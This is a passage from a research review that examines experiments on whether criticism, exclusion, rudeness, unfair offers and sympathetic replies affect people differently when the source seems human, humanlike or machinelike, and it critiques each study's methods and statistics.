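Gray thinks that victims also fill in the template and really do feel more pain. Ames and Fiske's results cannot settle this because their participants were bystanders adding up other people's losses. The results are more useful as a warning about questionnaires. If an experimenter describes a chatbot's insult and asks how harmful it was, people could rate the insult as more harmful when the chatbot is humanlike because they want to blame it, even if the insulted person would be no more upset.

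### The same adjectives from a person and a computer

Shocks and massages are very different from words. In the experiments closest to this report's question, Sebastian Schindler, Johanna Kissler and colleagues showed people the same adjectives as judgments of their personality, supposedly made by either a person or a computer. They used electrodes on the scalp to record how the brain responded to each word.

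In *It's all in your head*, the earliest of the experiments described here, Schindler, Wegrzyn and colleagues (2014) filmed 16 people, mostly students, talking about their strengths and weaknesses. In one part of the session, participants believed that a stranger next door would watch the film and decide which adjectives fitted them. In another, they believed that a computer was choosing adjectives at random. The choices were random both times. Each adjective appeared in black, then changed colour at least a second and a half later to show whether it supposedly applied. The researchers analysed the response to the black word, while the participant was still waiting for the decision.

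Some brain responses come within about 200 milliseconds of a word appearing and mainly reflect attention. Another, the late positive potential, starts at around 400 milliseconds and is associated with evaluating the word more closely and storing it in memory. When participants expected a human verdict, they had a larger early response to every kind of word, including neutral ones. The late response over the centre and back of the head was larger for negative words than for neutral ones, but only when participants expected a human verdict. Further forward, it was larger for positive words than for neutral ones, whichever judge they expected.

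The amplification argument would predict the special result for negative words, but that result did not recur in the same form. Schindler, Vormbrock and Kissler (2019), in *Emotion in Context*, told 33 people that they would receive verdicts from a psychotherapist, a layperson and a computer acting at random. The late response was larger for both positive and negative words than for neutral ones, again only with a human sender. Early responses to all words were also larger with a human sender, and largest with the psychotherapist. In a companion experiment, 30 people did not find out who was judging until the verdict came. There, only positive words produced a reliably larger late response than neutral ones.

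Schindler and colleagues also summarise their group's earlier experiments, which examined responses once the feedback appeared. Emotional feedback from a supposed human also produced stronger responses in those experiments, whether it was flattering or not. Together, the experiments suggest that people respond more strongly to emotional words when they believe a human sent them. Only the smallest experiment found an effect specific to negative words.

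The late brain response also grows when people read compliments, so a larger response does not show that a reader was hurt. In the experiments on waiting for a verdict, participants did not yet know whether anyone had called them boring. They may have been dreading the verdict, or simply paying attention because the word was about to become relevant.

The choice of computer causes another problem. The human had watched participants describe themselves and was supposedly judging them, while the computer was choosing words at random. If a random program calls you boring, you have no reason to dwell on it because you have learned nothing about yourself. Dafoe and colleagues describe this problem, in which a label changes other beliefs along with the one of interest. A chatbot that has read a student's essay is much more like the human judge than like the random program. A better comparison would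 use a computer that participants believed had analysed the film.

The verdicts also differed in timing. In the 2014 experiment, the computer's verdict always arrived after exactly 1.5 seconds, while the human's took up to a second longer. The varying delay made the human more believable, but it may also have made the wait more tense.

In a later experiment that measured behaviour as well as brain responses, *Encoding in a social feedback context*, Schindler, Vormbrock and Kissler (2022) let 24 people accept or reject each adjective as a description of themselves. Participants were somewhat more likely to accept adjectives from the supposed human (*p* = .033), with no sign that this depended on whether the adjective was positive, neutral or negative. This is evidence of influence rather than hurt, although Ines would probably be more hurt by "not bright enough" if she also believed it.

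A week later, participants took a surprise memory test. They recognised negative words from the human more accurately than those from the computer, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .12). If the human's unkind words had hurt much more, one might have expected a larger difference, though a test on 24 people could easily miss a moderate one.

### Sympathy from a human or an AI

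Experiments on kind words have involved many more people. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* summarises nine studies by Rubin and colleagues (2025), with more than 6,000 participants in several countries. Participants wrote about an emotional experience they had had and received a sympathetic reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but half the participants believed that a person had written theirs. The replies seemed more empathic to these participants than to those who knew that an AI had written theirs.

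The size of the difference depended on the kind of empathy. Psychologists distinguish understanding what someone feels (cognitive empathy), sharing the feeling (affective or emotional empathy) and caring enough to want to help (motivational empathy). When Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that mainly expressed understanding, the label made almost no difference, but people rated replies that expressed shared feeling or concern higher if they thought a human had written them. Many participants also chose to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI's immediately. Some were willing to wait for a human to read what they had written, even without a reply.

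So people seem willing to believe that an AI understands them but not that it feels for them. If sympathy matters to people only when they think its source can feel, the same may be true of contempt. Perceived experience would then matter more than Yam and colleagues allow.

Story and colleagues found an effect of kindness but not of selfishness, so something that makes kind words feel kinder may not make cruel words feel crueller. Kind words alone could still produce amplification in the statistical sense. If a human label makes sympathy feel better and leaves insults exactly as painful as before, the gap between the two grows, even though people who receive insults are no worse off.

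A more recent pair of experiments seems at first to contradict Rubin and colleagues. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) used 50 pieces of advice that humans had written for a friend facing a break-up and 50 that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had written. They told participants that the advice came from a human or from an AI, regardless of its real source, or told them nothing about the source. Participants preferred the AI's advice (*d* = 0.41), even when they thought an AI had written what they were reading. The labels had no significant effect on any rating.

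However, 288 of the 931 participants (31 per cent) could not correctly recall what the instructions had told them about the author. Festor and colleagues excluded them, but so many failures suggest that the label had made little impression on the others either, some of whom may have guessed the answer to the multiple-choice question. The exclusions may also have upset the random assignment, since they left 268 people with the AI label, 218 with the human label and only 155 with no label. If the groups started at about the same size, the exclusions removed far more people from some than from others, and those who remained may have differed in more than the label they saw.

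The second experiment, with 500 people after exclusions, repeated the label on every page and added a small picture of a person or a robot. This time, advice labeled as human was rated higher for quality (*d* = 0.26) and emotional empathy (*d* = 0.21). Ratings of cognitive and motivational empathy were also higher but did not meet the researchers' strict threshold of *p* < .01. Participants still preferred the advice that the AI had actually written, by a wider margin than before (*d* = 0.53).

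Festor and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to the earlier research, but most of the conflict disappears when the effect of the wording is separated from the effect of the label. Participants preferred the AI's advice, which was better written, but they rated the same advice slightly higher when they believed a human had written it. Amplification concerns identical words, and for identical words the results of the second experiment broadly agree with those of Rubin and colleagues. The preference for the AI's writing has no bearing on amplification, though it does suggest that a message's content can matter more than its apparent sender.

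The participants were also in different positions. Those in Festor and colleagues' experiments judged advice given to somebody else, while those in Rubin and colleagues' had just described something that had happened to them. Even Rubin and colleagues' participants mostly rated how empathic the reply was, which is a judgement about the message. Yin and colleagues (2024), in a study that Festor and colleagues review, came closer to measuring a feeling by asking people who had described a difficult situation whether the reply made them feel heard. Replies from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, made people feel more heard than replies from humans did, as long as the recipients believed that a human had written them.

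## Do insults, criticism and exclusion hurt less from a machine?

Kind words seem to lose some of their value when people believe an AI wrote them. Whether unkind treatment also hurts less depends on the type of treatment. Exclusion by a computer seems to hurt about as much as exclusion by people, whereas criticism from an AI probably causes less shame than criticism from a person and may cause more anger.

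### Exclusion

Psychologists often study exclusion with Cyberball, an online game of catch. The participant plays with two or three other characters and clicks on one of them to throw the ball whenever it arrives. Participants are told that other participants control these characters, but a program controls them all. Some participants get their fair share of throws. Others get the ball twice at the start and never again, while the other characters keep throwing it to one another without explanation. A typical game has thirty throws and takes less than five minutes. Researchers then usually ask about mood and about four needs: belonging, self-esteem, control and the sense that one's existence is meaningful.

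*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) pooled 120 studies of Cyberball, a game in which strangers play catch for a few minutes. The studies had 11,869 participants in total. On the first measure after the game, excluded players were worse off than included ones by an average of about 1.4 standard deviations, a very large effect for such a short game. On the last measure, which the reviewers estimate came about five minutes after the game, the difference was still about 0.76. These averages compare exclusion with inclusion, so they do not show whether it matters who does the excluding.

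Cyberball is well suited to that question because it involves no words. The program can make the same throws in the same order whether participants believe they are playing with people or with a computer, and there is no tone of voice for them to interpret differently.

Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, looked for a form of exclusion too trivial to hurt. In their first experiment, exclusion hurt participants who believed the other players were a computer about as much as those who believed they were people. In the second, some participants were also told that the other players, human or computer, were following instructions about where to throw the ball. Exclusion was still about as unpleasant, even though players with no choice could not be snubbing anyone. This differs from the shock experiments, in which pain felt worse when someone intended it. Grekin and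 colleagues reported that excluded participants felt angry as well as left out, even when they knew they were playing against a scripted computer.

However, the experiments had only 62 and 77 participants. In the first experiment, the gap between human and computer players was 0.11 standard deviations on the first measure, according to Hartgerink and colleagues' data. With about fifteen people in each of the four groups, the margin of error is roughly 1.1 standard deviations either way, so the experiment could have missed a large difference.

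*Social pain by non-social agents* (Jauch, Rudert and Greifeneder, 2022) provides much better evidence. It reports four studies with 1,048 participants in total, using three different ways of excluding people. Bayesian analyses consistently favoured the conclusion that exclusion by a machine immediately threatened people's needs as much as exclusion by a person. People's later reactions and their readiness to punish the source of the exclusion were also similar in both cases.

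Experiments with other changes to Cyberball suggest that the scales have some room to reveal a difference, although the game may hurt so much that excluded players' answers bunch at the bottom. Hartgerink and colleagues found 52 experiments that varied something besides exclusion, such as which group the other players belonged to. On average, the extra variable changed the effect of exclusion on the first measure by 0.46 standard deviations, and some of that change occurred among excluded players. Publication bias may have inflated this figure.

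It is less clear why exclusion by a computer hurts. Exclusion may be painful whether or not there is a mind behind it, or participants may feel snubbed because a character that catches and throws a ball seems enough like a person, even though they know it is a computer. Jauch and colleagues report that anthropomorphism plays a role in the similarity between the effects of exclusion by computers and by people, which lends some support to the second explanation. If that explanation is right, exclusion by a computer hurts as much as exclusion by a person only because participants treat the computer partly as a person, and exclusion by a less humanlike machine might hurt less.

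### Unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Although responders would get more money by accepting, they reject offers of about a fifth of the total roughly half the time, often because the offer has made them angry.

In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues, 2003), 19 people played as responders in a brain scanner. They first met ten people, and believed they were playing once with each of them and ten times with a computer. Both sources made the same ten offers to split $10: five of $5, one of $3, two of $2 and two of $1. Participants accepted every even split but rejected low offers significantly more often when they came from people (*p* = .02 for $1 and *p* = .003 for $2).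 Low offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region involved in pain, anger and disgust, but also in hunger and thirst.

The offers were identical, but the sources differed in more than their label. Before each offer, participants saw either a name and a photograph or a picture of a computer, so humanlike cues changed too. More importantly, rejecting a $1 offer punishes a human proposer by denying them $9, but punishes nobody if the proposer is a computer. Participants might have been just as annoyed with the computer but seen no point in giving up $1 to retaliate.

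*There's Something about a Fair Split* describes an experiment that comes closer to isolating the decision itself. Fifty people received offers of a fifth of the total, which either the proposer had chosen freely or a computer had chosen in the proposer's place. They rejected 33.2 per cent of the offers that the proposer chose and 30.5 per cent of those that the computer chose. This difference is statistically significant but small, perhaps because a human proposer stood to gain from the offer either way. The alternative to the offer had a much larger effect. Participants rejected 47.3 per cent of these offers when the alternative was an even split and 22.3 per cent when there was no alternative.

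Other experiments have found larger and smaller gaps. In *Money talks*, 28 participants rejected 34 per cent of proposals from people and 18 per cent of those from computers, counting fair and unfair proposals together. *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* used a version in which a third player receives a share but makes no decisions. Responders accepted 52 per cent of human offers and 53 per cent of computer offers.

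Perceived personhood amplifies the harm of an unfair offer only if the source matters more for unfair offers than for fair ones. Dunn, Evans and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity*, giving 51 people a fixed set of offers for splitting £10. Participants rejected more of the unfair offers when they thought a person, rather than a computer, had made them (*p* = .04). But the interaction between fairness and source disappeared in a multilevel analysis, which accounts for each person making many decisions. As in Schindler and colleagues' experiments, participants also believed that the computer was choosing at random, so they might react differently to an AI that seemed to have decided they deserved £1.

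Even a reliable gap in rejections would be evidence about retaliation, not hurt. Shechtman and Horowitz similarly found that people made fewer hostile remarks to a bossy partner when they thought it was a program. But Jauch and colleagues' participants punished computers about as much as people. This difference may be partly because rejecting an offer means giving up money, whereas exclusion experiments often measure aggression through blasts of noise or helpings of hot sauce, which participants can hand out without losing anything.

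### Criticism, mistakes and rudeness

In *Shame or Anger?*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 265 full-time workers in China to read about an employee whose work had fallen short. The negative feedback came from a leader called Li Ming in one version and from an AI evaluation system called AX-300 in the other. On five-point scales, participants expected the employee to feel more shame after the leader's feedback (3.57, against 2.88 for the AI's) and more anger after the AI's (2.25, against 2.05 for the leader's).

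The result is much stronger for shame than for anger. The paper gives effect sizes of 0.78 for shame and 0.76 for anger, but these figures match the standard deviations of the ratings. The averages imply effect sizes of about 0.89 for shame and 0.27 for anger. Both anger ratings are well below the midpoint of the scale, so participants mostly doubted that Chen Yu would be angry with either source.

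The feedback may not have been identical, either. Liao and colleagues say that only the source changed, but they also describe the leader's version as emphasising personal evaluation and the AI's as emphasising data. Even the same words would have different consequences, because a leader may have power over Chen Yu's career and will remember what happened. Those consequences could increase shame even if it made no difference that the leader has a mind.

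A more basic limitation is that nobody in the experiment was criticized. Participants predicted how a fictional employee would feel, and they may have relied on stereotypes of stern bosses and unfeeling software. A separate survey asked 659 employees at nine companies about their own feelings. Those who reported more negative feedback from their leader also reported more shame, and those who reported more from AI also reported more anger. But the survey could not hold the feedback constant, and employees evaluated by AI may have different jobs from those evaluated by a leader.

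Mistakes show a different pattern from performance reviews. *Why human mistakes hurt more?* (Qin, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) compared errors by human and AI agents in an experiment with 250 participants. The human's errors produced stronger negative emotions, whether minor or serious. The same mistake can suggest that a person was careless or that a program is faulty. Amplification would require the gap between reactions to human and AI errors to widen as the errors got worse, so a gap at both levels of severity is not enough to show it.

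Qin and colleagues also measured how much feeling and agency participants saw in the AI. People who thought AI had less capacity to feel than humans reacted more strongly to human errors, but the gap was smaller among those who credited AI with more feeling. Perceived agency made no significant difference. This fits poorly with Yam and colleagues' argument that agency matters most and the capacity to feel hardly matters, though their argument concerns criticism, not mistakes. Qin and colleagues' finding is only a correlation, because they did not randomly assign people's beliefs about AI. The gap might also be smaller because people who see feelings in an AI mind human errors less, not because they mind the AI's errors more.

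In a bachelor's thesis, *Does it matter who is rude?*, Ludlage (2026) found that 104 participants' emotions depended on whether their chat partner was polite or rude, but not on whether they thought it was human. However, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini generated every conversation live, so no two participants received the same insults. Studies of rudeness also need to measure each emotion separately, because a total score for negative emotion could show no difference if rudeness from a machine caused less shame but more anger than rudeness from a person.

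### The fear of being judged

People can worry about being judged even by someone who is being kind to them. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, tested whether people worry less about being judged by an AI.

In one experiment, 600 employed Americans imagined working in a university bookstore and arriving half an hour late because of a traffic jam. They listened to a recording of their supervisor being rude to them, then wrote about it either to a coworker or to an AI system. After a short wait, everyone heard the same recorded message of support.

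Participants who thought the message came from the AI worried less about what their supporter thought of them. Their worry averaged 3.00 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.45 for those who thought it came from the coworker (*d* = −0.44). They also reported less anxiety (*d* = −0.57), less stress (*d* = −0.37) and less negative emotion in general (*d* = −0.28).

A coworker might gossip or bring the matter up again, so Raveendhran and Foulk repeated the experiment with 1,099 people and added a stranger from a support hotline. Fear averaged 2.80 with the AI, 3.12 with the stranger and 3.21 with the coworker. The two human averages did not differ significantly, so familiarity does not seem to be the main reason fear was lower with the AI.

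These comparisons are unusually rigorous, with identical recordings, random assignment and large samples. But the message was meant to comfort people, so they cannot show whether criticism hurts less from an AI. People were still more anxious after hearing from a human, which suggests that some of the extra anxiety with a human critic would not come from the criticism.

Raveendhran and Foulk also calculated an indirect effect, in which an AI label reduced fear of being judged and lower fear went with less distress. But distress could also make people more afraid of being judged, which would produce the same link between fear and distress.

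The data are from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and people who have since discussed their private lives with chatbots may be less sure that nobody is judging them. The available evidence suggests the difference has lasted. In 2023, Raveendhran and Foulk had 448 people describe a recent bad encounter to a real person or a real AI. Those who talked to the AI were again less afraid of being judged, although the replies were no longer identical. In early 2025, they asked 199 people how capable they thought humans and AI systems were of judging people negatively. The averages were 6.20 out of 7 for humans and 3.76 for AI.

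An insult from an AI might also hurt more because it is unexpected. Raveendhran and Foulk found that people expected little empathy from AI and that, after real conversations, they thought it had exceeded their expectations by more than human supporters had. Similarly, someone who expects software to be neutral may be more startled by an insult from it than by one from a person. The experiments did not include insults from the AI, so this is only a possibility, but such surprise would counteract the relief of dealing with something that seems unlikely to judge.

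### Why exclusion may be different

Kipling Williams, one of the psychologists who introduced Cyberball, has proposed an evolutionary explanation for why the source of exclusion matters so little. He suggests that people evolved to be oversensitive to signs of exclusion, presumably because a false alarm was less dangerous than failing to notice that the group was turning against them. The initial pain would therefore be a reflex, and should be much the same whoever does the excluding. People think about what happened and who was responsible only afterwards.

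Shame and anger seem to belong to this later stage because both depend on how people interpret an event. Someone who feels ashamed usually thinks they have fallen short in somebody's eyes, and someone who feels angry usually has something to blame. If so, the source could have no effect on questionnaire answers about the first few minutes of exclusion but a large effect on answers about shame or anger.

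But the evidence on timing does not fit very well. If the source began to matter once people had time to reflect, Jauch and colleagues should have found a difference in later reactions, and they did not. Hartgerink and colleagues also found little sign that the first reaction is especially resistant to circumstances. Across all outcomes, other variables changed the effect of exclusion by 0.46 standard deviations on the first measure and 0.19 on the last, with overlapping confidence intervals. When Hartgerink and colleagues looked only at the four needs, the change was larger on the last measure, as Williams predicted (0.39 and 0.77). It was larger on the first measure when they kept only questions that clearly asked about feelings during the game or after it (0.37 and 0.13), though just eight studies contributed to the later figure.

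A simpler explanation is that exclusion deprives people of something no matter who excludes them. A player who never gets the ball has no part in the game and no control over it, so they can truthfully report a loss of belonging and control even if the other players are software. Shame, by contrast, requires an evaluator whose opinion matters. Liao and colleagues expected a leader's criticism to cause more shame partly because a leader's opinion affects an employee's standing at work.

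Anger depends more on whether the treatment seems unfair. A person who keeps $9 out of $10 can seem unfair. An appraisal system can too, if it ignores the circumstances and gives employees no chance to reply, which is how Liao and colleagues explain the extra anger at AI. This would help explain why people are sometimes angrier at humans and sometimes angrier at machines.

If this explanation is right, insults should usually work more like criticism than like exclusion, because an insult by itself takes away little except someone's good opinion. The sentence that Ines, Tom and Ruth received combines a verdict with a report about other people. The verdict, "You are not bright enough for this course", should cause more shame when it comes from a teaching assistant. If Ruth believes the report, "Your classmates can tell", she will think she has lost the respect of students she sees every week,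 and it will hardly matter that a marking program told her.

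## Does a more humanlike AI make the same bad output worse?

Tom and Ruth both know that software wrote the sentence about their essays, but only Tom's software has a name and a warm voice. If Tom is more hurt, it cannot be because he thinks a person is judging him. The closest tests of whether perceived personhood amplifies harm are therefore experiments that vary humanlike cues while everyone knows the source is a machine.

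Few researchers have tested whether the same bad output is worse coming from a more humanlike AI, and their results conflict. In one laboratory experiment, students who met a humanlike robot boss rated robots higher on agency than students who met a plain one, but both groups found the boss's criticism about equally abusive. In customer service, humanlike chatbots did worse than machinelike ones in some experiments and better in others.

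### A robot boss called Paul

Yam and colleagues invited 179 undergraduates at a large Asian university to what they said was a study of decisions in sport. To make the students care about the result, the experimenter mentioned that a rival university was also taking part. A robot ran the session, and each participant sat beside another student who was secretly working for the researchers.

For half the participants, the robot had an animated face and a male American voice, and introduced itself as Paul. For the other half, it had a blank screen and a mechanical voice, and introduced itself as Robot 17,541. The rest of the script was the same.

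Participants first took a quiz on obscure rules of football. The robot told them that they had scored far below average, added "This is very bad", and asked the other student to make up for the participant's poor performance. Participants then played thirty rounds of a passing game. This time, the robot told them that fewer than 3 per cent of people did so badly on both tasks, and that the participant was pulling the team down. Both tasks were obscure enough that no participant could tell how well they had done.

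Afterwards, participants rated the robot on seven statements, including "ridiculed me" and "was rude to me". They also got a knob that supposedly diverted power from the robot, slowing its thinking at higher settings and putting it into something like a coma at the maximum of seven. Yam and colleagues treated the setting as a measure of retaliation. In a second experiment, 164 students watched the robot criticise the other student instead.

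Meeting Paul raised agency ratings by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale among those who received the criticism (*d* = 0.43) and by 0.42 points among those who watched (*d* = 0.37). Students who gave higher agency ratings also found the robot more abusive, and those who found it more abusive turned the knob further. The indirect effect of Paul's features on perceived abuse, through agency, was 0.17 points in the first experiment and 0.14 in the second. Both effects were statistically significant, the second barely. Yam and colleagues conclude that humanlike features can backfire when a robot gives negative feedback.

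### A possible pathway without a total effect

On average, students who met Paul felt about as abused as students who met Robot 17,541, a comparison that the indirect effects do not measure. The correlation between the robot's version and perceived abuse was −0.01 for recipients and 0.04 for observers. The correlation between its version and the knob setting was 0.01 for recipients and 0.07 for observers. None of these correlations is distinguishable from zero.

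For recipients, the correlation of −0.01 means Paul seemed about 0.02 points *less* abusive than Robot 17,541. If agency added 0.17 points, something else about Paul, such as being more likeable, must have subtracted about 0.19.

Another possibility is that agency added nothing. Students completed the questionnaire before the robot criticised them, so the criticism could not have influenced their answers. But the questionnaire asked what "robots" can do, not what this robot could do. Students who already thought highly of robots' minds may have taken any robot's criticism personally, which would link agency to perceived abuse whether or not Paul's features mattered.

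Yam and colleagues also ran the analysis with the order reversed, with perceived abuse before agency, and the indirect effect disappeared. They present this as a check on their explanation, but it is a weak one. The reversed chain starts with the effect of Paul's features on perceived abuse, and there was almost no such effect, so the indirect effect was bound to be near zero whichever way the causation runs.

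A pilot experiment that Yam and colleagues describe in a footnote provides some evidence of a total effect. They showed 296 people online a video of a man, the humanlike robot or the plain robot giving negative feedback. Viewers rated the humanlike robot as significantly more abusive than the plain one, at 4.13 against 3.68. The man scored 4.37, not significantly different from the humanlike robot. The table compares the two robots across all three experiments. The intervals are approximate, and the differences in perceived abuse for the laboratory experiments were converted from correlations into points.

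| Experiment | Extra agency with the humanlike robot | Extra perceived abuse | 95% interval for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online video | 1.21 | 0.45 | 0.08 to 0.82 |
| Laboratory, recipients | 0.49 | −0.02 | −0.38 to 0.33 |
| Laboratory, observers | 0.42 | 0.09 | −0.25 to 0.42 |

The intervals for these three results overlap a good deal, so the results conflict less than they seem to. An average that gives more weight to the more precise results shows an increase in perceived abuse of about 0.16 points, with an interval from just below zero to a little under 0.4. Humanlike features may therefore make criticism seem slightly more abusive, or they may make no difference.

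The humanlike features also changed agency ratings more than twice as much in the video as in the laboratory, which could explain why only the video produced a clear difference in abuse. Paul was not very humanlike. Yam and colleagues showed the robots' opening instructions to another 200 people, who rated Paul's humanness at an average of 2.7 on a five-point scale and the plain version's at 2.1. A modern voice assistant might well produce a larger contrast.

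None of the experiments included praise or neutral feedback, so none can measure amplification. Without that comparison, the knob settings are also hard to interpret. Students set the knob between 3.5 and 3.9 on average, but the instructions began by mentioning that the robot used a lot of electricity, so some students may have been saving power. Others may have spared Paul because putting him in a coma felt cruel, which would hide any extra anger.

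The abuse questions concern whether the robot wronged the student, not how much the student was hurt. Paul also raised ratings of agency but not of experience, which averaged only about 2 out of 7. If contempt hurts because it is a feeling, a robot that people credit with so little feeling is a poor test of that harm.

### Disappointment without malice

People might react worse to a humanlike machine, even without suspecting it of bad intentions, because they expected more of it and feel let down. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) explains in this way why humanlike chatbots did badly with angry customers.

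In the first experiment, 197 people imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken and that the replacement would come too late. To make some of them angry, their version of the story also included a late delivery and a customer service line that had put them on hold and kept transferring them. Everyone then used a simulated chat. Half dealt with "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a picture and used "I", and half with "the Automated Customer Service Center". Both versions followed the same steps and ended with a promise that someone would contact the participant.

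Angry customers rated their satisfaction at 2.09 out of 5 with Jamie and 2.58 with the automated centre. Those who had read the calmer story were slightly more satisfied with Jamie (3.44 against 3.16), but that difference was not significant. The effect of using Jamie differed significantly between the two groups (*p* = .02). In a separate experiment with a sad story, customers were clearly more satisfied with Jamie (2.53 against 1.90), so not every bad mood turned people against the humanlike chatbot. Crolic and colleagues argue that anger in particular makes people look for someone to hold responsible.

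Another of the experiments comes close to testing amplification. All 365 participants read a story designed to make them angry. The chatbot solved the problem for some and gave the others a vague answer. After a vague answer, people rated the company 4.28 out of 7 if they had used the humanlike chatbot and 5.06 if they had used the machinelike one. A version with Jamie's name and first-person wording but no picture fell in between, at 4.69. When the chatbot solved the problem, ratings did not differ significantly between the three versions. Amplification would produce this pattern, with the solved problem as the harmless output. But the direct test of whether the version's effect depended on the chatbot's answer narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = .07).

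To test their explanation, Crolic and colleagues asked 171 people what they expected of the chatbot before they used it and, afterwards, how well it had done. People expected more of Jamie than of the automated centre (5.50 against 4.94 out of 7) but rated the two about equally afterwards. Angry customers who had used Jamie were 0.84 points less willing to buy from the company than those who had used the automated centre. However, the indirect effect through expectations was only about 0.07, and the analysis did not show that it was larger for angry customers than for calm ones. Disappointment may be part of the explanation, but most of the difference in this experiment remains unexplained.

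The last experiment gives better evidence because it varied expectations at random. Some of the 302 angry customers first read a warning that the chatbot would do its best but was "just a bot", so they shouldn't get their hopes up. Without the warning, people thought less of the company after using Jamie (3.90 against 4.63), but with it there was no significant difference (4.32 against 4.25). However, the warning also reminded people that Jamie is a machine, so it could have worked by lowering perceived personhood, and with it any suspicion that Jamie did not care, rather than by lowering expectations of good service.

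Crolic and colleagues also analysed 461,689 chats between customers and a telecommunications company's chatbot. Every customer saw the same cartoon woman with a name and a page of likes and dislikes, so the researchers could not compare humanlike and machinelike versions. Instead, they counted how often customers used the chatbot's name, as a sign that they were treating it as a person. Using the name was associated with lower satisfaction only among customers who showed anger. The study has the advantage of using real complaints, but angry customers may use the name to scold the chatbot, so name use could be a symptom of a chat that was already going badly. Only 7.5 per cent of the chats had a rating, which the researchers adjusted for statistically, and the interaction between anger and name use was only just significant.

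Greater capability should affect disappointment and perceived malice differently. If Tom is upset because Maya is less capable than she seemed, a more capable Maya would upset him less. But if he thinks she meant to humiliate him, greater capability could upset him more, since the insult would be harder to dismiss as a malfunction. Crolic and colleagues expected the effect they found to fade as chatbots improved. It may already have faded for ordinary complaints, because their chatbots relied heavily on drop-down menus and current language models can easily handle the same requests.

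Insults can disappoint people too, though in a different way. Maya's warm voice may lead Tom to expect kindness, and the insult would then shock him more than it shocks Ruth, who didn't expect any. Crolic and colleagues' questions about expectations mostly concerned getting things done. Only one, about whether the chatbot would say things to calm the customer down, related to kindness.

### Bad offers and selfish motives

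Motives matter more when a machine makes someone a poor offer. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, give the example of a passenger who takes an Uber into town and finds that the ride back costs three times as much. They found that when an offer is worse than expected, people are more satisfied and more likely to buy if it comes from an AI than if it comes from a human. When the offer is better than expected, people respond better to a human.

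Garvey and colleagues attribute both results to perceived intentions. A person seems greedy for tripling the price and generous for cutting it, whereas an AI seems neither. This is close to the amplification argument, since bad news feels worse and good news feels better when it comes from a human. It also fits the evidence that events feel worse when people see an unkind intention behind them.

If people react less strongly to an AI's offers because they see weaker intentions behind them, making the AI look human should bring back some of the resentment of bad offers as well as some of the gratitude for good ones. Garvey and colleagues report that people responded more favourably to a better-than-expected offer from a service robot with a humanlike body and face than from a more machinelike AI, because the humanlike robot seemed to have stronger intentions. The abstract of the full article,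 *Bad News?* (2023), suggests that companies can use humanlike design both to get credit for good offers and to reduce blame for bad ones. But stronger perceived intentions should increase the blame for a bad offer, so the advice makes sense only if companies make the AI less humanlike when the news is bad. The American Marketing Association draws that conclusion in *Strategies for Leveraging AI in the Customer Experience* and warns that a humanized AI can arouse suspicion when it delivers unexpectedly bad news.

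The result for good offers cannot show this by itself because, as with sympathetic replies, humanlike cues could make good news better without changing the effect of bad news.

A bad offer can also do financial harm. A passenger who resents the triple fare may take the bus, while one who isn't bothered by it pays. Garvey and colleagues call this a "blind spot" and question whether companies should use AI to get past customers' resistance to poor offers. A machinelike source may do the passenger more financial harm because its offer is less annoying.

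### When the machinelike chatbot did worse

*When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, by Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues, reports the opposite of what Crolic and colleagues found. In three experiments, people looked at images of a chat in which a customer failed to make a booking, then rated how much they would avoid the company.

In all three samples, avoidance was higher after a machinelike chatbot failed than after a humanlike one did. Among 286 business students imagining a restaurant booking, avoidance averaged 5.95 on a seven-point scale for the machinelike chatbot, 5.62 for the humanlike one, and 5.31 for a human employee who failed in the same way. Among 169 people in the United Kingdom, the chatbot averages were 5.46 and 5.12. The difference was largest among 176 patients visiting a hospital in South Asia, who imagined failing to get a doctor's appointment (4.66 against 3.46).

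In the hospital experiment, the difference also depended on how much the appointment mattered. When it was for minor tooth pain, average avoidance was 3.97 with the machinelike chatbot and 3.66 with the humanlike one, which is not a significant difference. When it was for a critical problem a week after heart surgery, the averages were 5.07 and 3.04. Greater stakes raised avoidance by 1.10 points with the machinelike chatbot and lowered it by 0.62 with the humanlike one. This interaction was highly significant, and it is the reverse of amplification if we treat the toothache as the less harmful failure. The result is still strange, because it is unclear why people would be less put off when a humanlike chatbot fails them after heart surgery than when it fails them over a sore tooth.

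Kuanr and colleagues think a machinelike chatbot leaves customers feeling stuck, which distresses them and leads them to avoid the company. With a humanlike chatbot, customers may believe they can explain the problem and work towards a solution. In the second experiment, distress statistically explained part of the difference in avoidance. But the researchers did not randomize distress, and participants only imagined the failure.

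The wording of the chats also differed. The humanlike chatbot wrote in the first person, while the machinelike one called itself "it". In the second and third experiments, the humanlike chatbot did better only when the chat had a sociable style, with phrases such as "Yes, Dear. Happy to help." Perhaps "Dear" sounded friendly from a chatbot with a name and a picture but absurd from one that called itself "it". If so, the machinelike chatbot would have done badly because the sociable style did not suit it, rather than because it seemed to lack a mind.

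Friendlier wording may also soften bad news, though that is a separate question from whether the same words hurt more when the AI seems more human. In a study by Mulcahy, Riedel and colleagues (2024), *Avoiding excessive AI service agent anthropomorphism*, 242 people imagined a bank's chatbot giving them bad news about a car loan. One version used "I" and expressed emotion, and the other did neither. They report that the warmer version made people less anxious about AI, which went with more trust in the message and, through that, greater well-being. The indirect effect on well-being was tiny (0.01), and the paper's description of how the two conditions were coded is inconsistent, so the printed figures don't settle the direction of the effect. They advise against combining warm wording with a very human appearance because of the "uncanny valley", the idea that machines become unsettling when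 they look almost human.

### Why the results might conflict

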